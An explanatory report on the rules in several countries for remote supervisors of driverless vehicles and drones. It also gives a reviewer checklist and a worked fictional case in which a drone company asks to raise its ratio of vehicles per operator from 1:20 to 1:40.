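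Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a lorry, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must act without delay when the vehicle signals a need to switch off the automated driving, but the Act sets no numerical time limit and no ratio of vehicles to supervisors. The 2022 implementing ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. Remote driving falls under a separate five-year trial that began in December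 2025, in which the remote person counts as the driver.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. If a company's staff watched every car, ready to brake, the cars would therefore not meet this definition. Aviation regulators, by contrast, want a pilot who may have to take over to keep monitoring. For trips with no responsible person on board, the Act provides for a licensed company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. It leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and sets no supervision ratio.

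China's Ministry of Transport did set a ratio in its December 2023 guidelines. Robotaxi companies could use remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government consented and there was at least one staff member for every three vehicles. The staff also needed the professional qualification for that kind of transport. Regulators have reportedly loosened the ratio since.

California's April 2026 regulations cover both advice and remote driving, but they rely more on making companies disclose their response times than on limiting those times. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from the vehicles, so a company could meet it with a well-staffed telephone line even if its cars waited several minutes for an operator.

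### How France includes the operator in the safety case

France requires a company to include remote intervention in its safety demonstration if the transport system depends on it to operate safely. The demonstration is the evidence that the system is safe on its planned route or in its planned area, and it relies heavily on scenarios the vehicles may encounter there. In January 2024, the French Ministry for Transportation proposed a non-binding method for covering remote intervention in the demonstration.

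The company first lists everything its control centre does, from approving manoeuvres to talking to passengers and the fire brigade. It then asks whether each task acts on the automated driving system. Telling a shuttle to pass an obstacle acts on the system, so it is a remote intervention and only an authorised person may do it. Ordering a change of route or stopping point through the navigation system is also a remote intervention.

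Other tasks can also affect safety. If a fire crew calls to say that a street is about to close, whoever takes the call needs to pass the message on correctly. The ministry calls these "safety tasks". They belong in the safety demonstration too, and the people who perform them need authorisation under the company's safety management system, though not necessarily the authorisation for remote intervention. The company decides how to divide the tasks among its staff. A 2022 decree also separates the operators who intervene from a supervisor who checks that they follow the procedures.

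Finally, the company adds the operator to the driving scenarios. EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles already require scenarios in which the remote operator is absent or the remote equipment fails. The approval authority must also consider lost connections and operator mistakes or misunderstandings. For a shuttle stuck behind a lorry, the company would have to show what happens if the operator gives the right answer, approves an unsafe manoeuvre, never replies, or loses the connection halfway through.

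The ministry's document takes only the first steps towards this last stage and doesn't produce a ratio. But its scenario with an absent operator is relevant to setting one, because the shuttle gets no answer whether the operator is absent or busy with another vehicle. If the company shows that the shuttle stays safe without an answer, a higher ratio mainly affects delays. Otherwise, the company has to show that an operator will answer in time at the ratio it wants.

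### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can also start by asking what each vehicle does when no operator responds. The answer determines how strict the reviewer should be about the rest of the evidence.

| Evidence | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when nobody answers | A demonstration for each class of exception, with its cause still present | The company tested it only in good conditions |
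| Event definitions | The rules for counting, and a sample of raw records to classify independently | The rate fell in the month the definitions changed |
| Rates by class | Exceptions per vehicle-hour by area and weather, including those found without a request | One average for the whole fleet |
| Handling times | The full range, from opening an alert to finishing with it | An average without the slowest cases |
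| Burst tests | The largest credible shared cause, with the normal team at the requested ratio | The company spread the burst over a month of ordinary requests |
| Operator tests | Missed exceptions, errors and response times at the old and new ratios, for each operator | Workload ratings alone |
| Triggers for lowering the ratio | Measurable limits, a named person to act on them, and the time the reduction takes | A promise to review performance regularly |

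The reviewer also has to check what the ratio counts. For a drone company, N should usually be the largest number of aircraft in the air at once, and m the number of people available to respond at that moment. This excludes operators on a break and managers who aren't trained to handle exceptions.

### A request to go from 1:20 to 1:40

Larkfield, a fictional drone delivery company, has four operators on duty and up to 80 drones in the air. It wants to fly 160 with the same four people. The flights last 20 minutes, and the operators share one queue of alerts. Larkfield's application begins with a year of records:

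| Class of exception | Per 100 flight-hours | Average handling time | Operator time per 100 flight-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied landing site | 6 | 60 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Weather detour | 5 | 90 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Technical fault | 1 | 180 seconds | 3 minutes |

With 40 drones each, operators would spend 6.6 minutes of every hour on exceptions, a utilisation of 11%. If alerts arrived independently, only about one in 900 would have to wait. Larkfield concludes that its operators have plenty of time.

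The reviewer first finds that Larkfield changed its definition of an exception halfway through the year, when it stopped counting alerts that cleared before an operator had finished looking at them. Adding these alerts back gives three more exceptions per 100 flight-hours, at about 20 seconds each, and raises utilisation from 11% to just under 12%. Larkfield should correct its records, but the error doesn't affect the decision.

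The burst test matters much more. In the worst storm on record, a quarter of the drones needed new routes within about a minute. Each reroute took an operator 90 seconds, and the drones could circle for ten minutes before their software turned them towards home.

| | 80 drones (1:20) | 160 drones (1:40) |
|---|---|---|
| Drones needing a new route | 20 | 40 |
| Cases per operator | 5 | 10 |
| Time to clear them all | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
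| Drones without an answer after ten minutes | 0 | 16 |

Larkfield replies that those 16 drones would fly home. It has shown this many times in clear weather, but the storm may lie between the drones and their base. The reviewer therefore asks for simulations using real storm tracks, supported by flight tests of the same software. The results must show that a drone that gets no answer can find a safe way home or to another landing site with enough charge in reserve, and that the sites can receive 16 drones at about the same time.

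If Larkfield can show this, it will lose some parcels because of the missed deadlines. Otherwise, the storm limits it to 96 drones, a ratio of 1:24. A quarter of that fleet is 24 drones, which gives each operator six cases, and six cases take nine minutes. With 100 drones, one operator would have seven cases and need ten and a half minutes.

A group command could also solve the problem. Suppose one operator can work out a detour and send it to all 40 drones in four minutes. The team then has six minutes left, enough for 16 individual cases. The command would therefore have to work for at least 24 of the 40 drones. Larkfield would need to test this with storms of different shapes, because a detour that works for drones on one side of a storm might send those on the other side into it.

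Another weakness is that operators in the tests missed more wrong weather reports with 40 drones than with 20. The researchers planted 60 of these reports at each ratio, and the software accepted them without an alert. Operators noticed 54 (90%) with 20 drones but only 45 (75%) with 40, and Larkfield had set a pass mark of 90% before the test. A missed report would also affect twice as many of each operator's drones at the higher ratio. Operators answered every urgent alert on time at both ratios and gave similar workload ratings.

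The reviewer should refuse 1:40 for now. Two pieces of evidence could change that decision. The first is proof that the drones stay safe in a storm when operators can't reach them all in time, or that a group command lets operators reach them all in time. The second is a new test in which operators notice at least 90% of the wrong reports. Larkfield might pass that test by having its software compare two weather sources and raise an alert when they disagree. More records of quiet days wouldn't help, because nobody disputes that four operators can handle those.

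If Larkfield later passes, the approval should include triggers for returning to 1:20, such as a storm forecast near the route. With no extra operators available, the company would have to stop new departures. Its 20-minute flights are spread evenly, so half the drones would land within ten minutes. The trigger therefore has to take effect at least ten minutes before the storm arrives. The duty manager shouldn't be free to wait and see, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut.

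A missed urgent alert should also bring the ratio down until the company has explained the miss. A major software release should do the same, because the old rates may no longer apply. With 80 drones flying 12 hours a day, two days would produce about 19 technical faults at the old rate and 38 if the rate had doubled, a large enough difference to notice. Storms are much rarer, so Larkfield would have to repeat the storm simulations with the new software before returning to 1:40.
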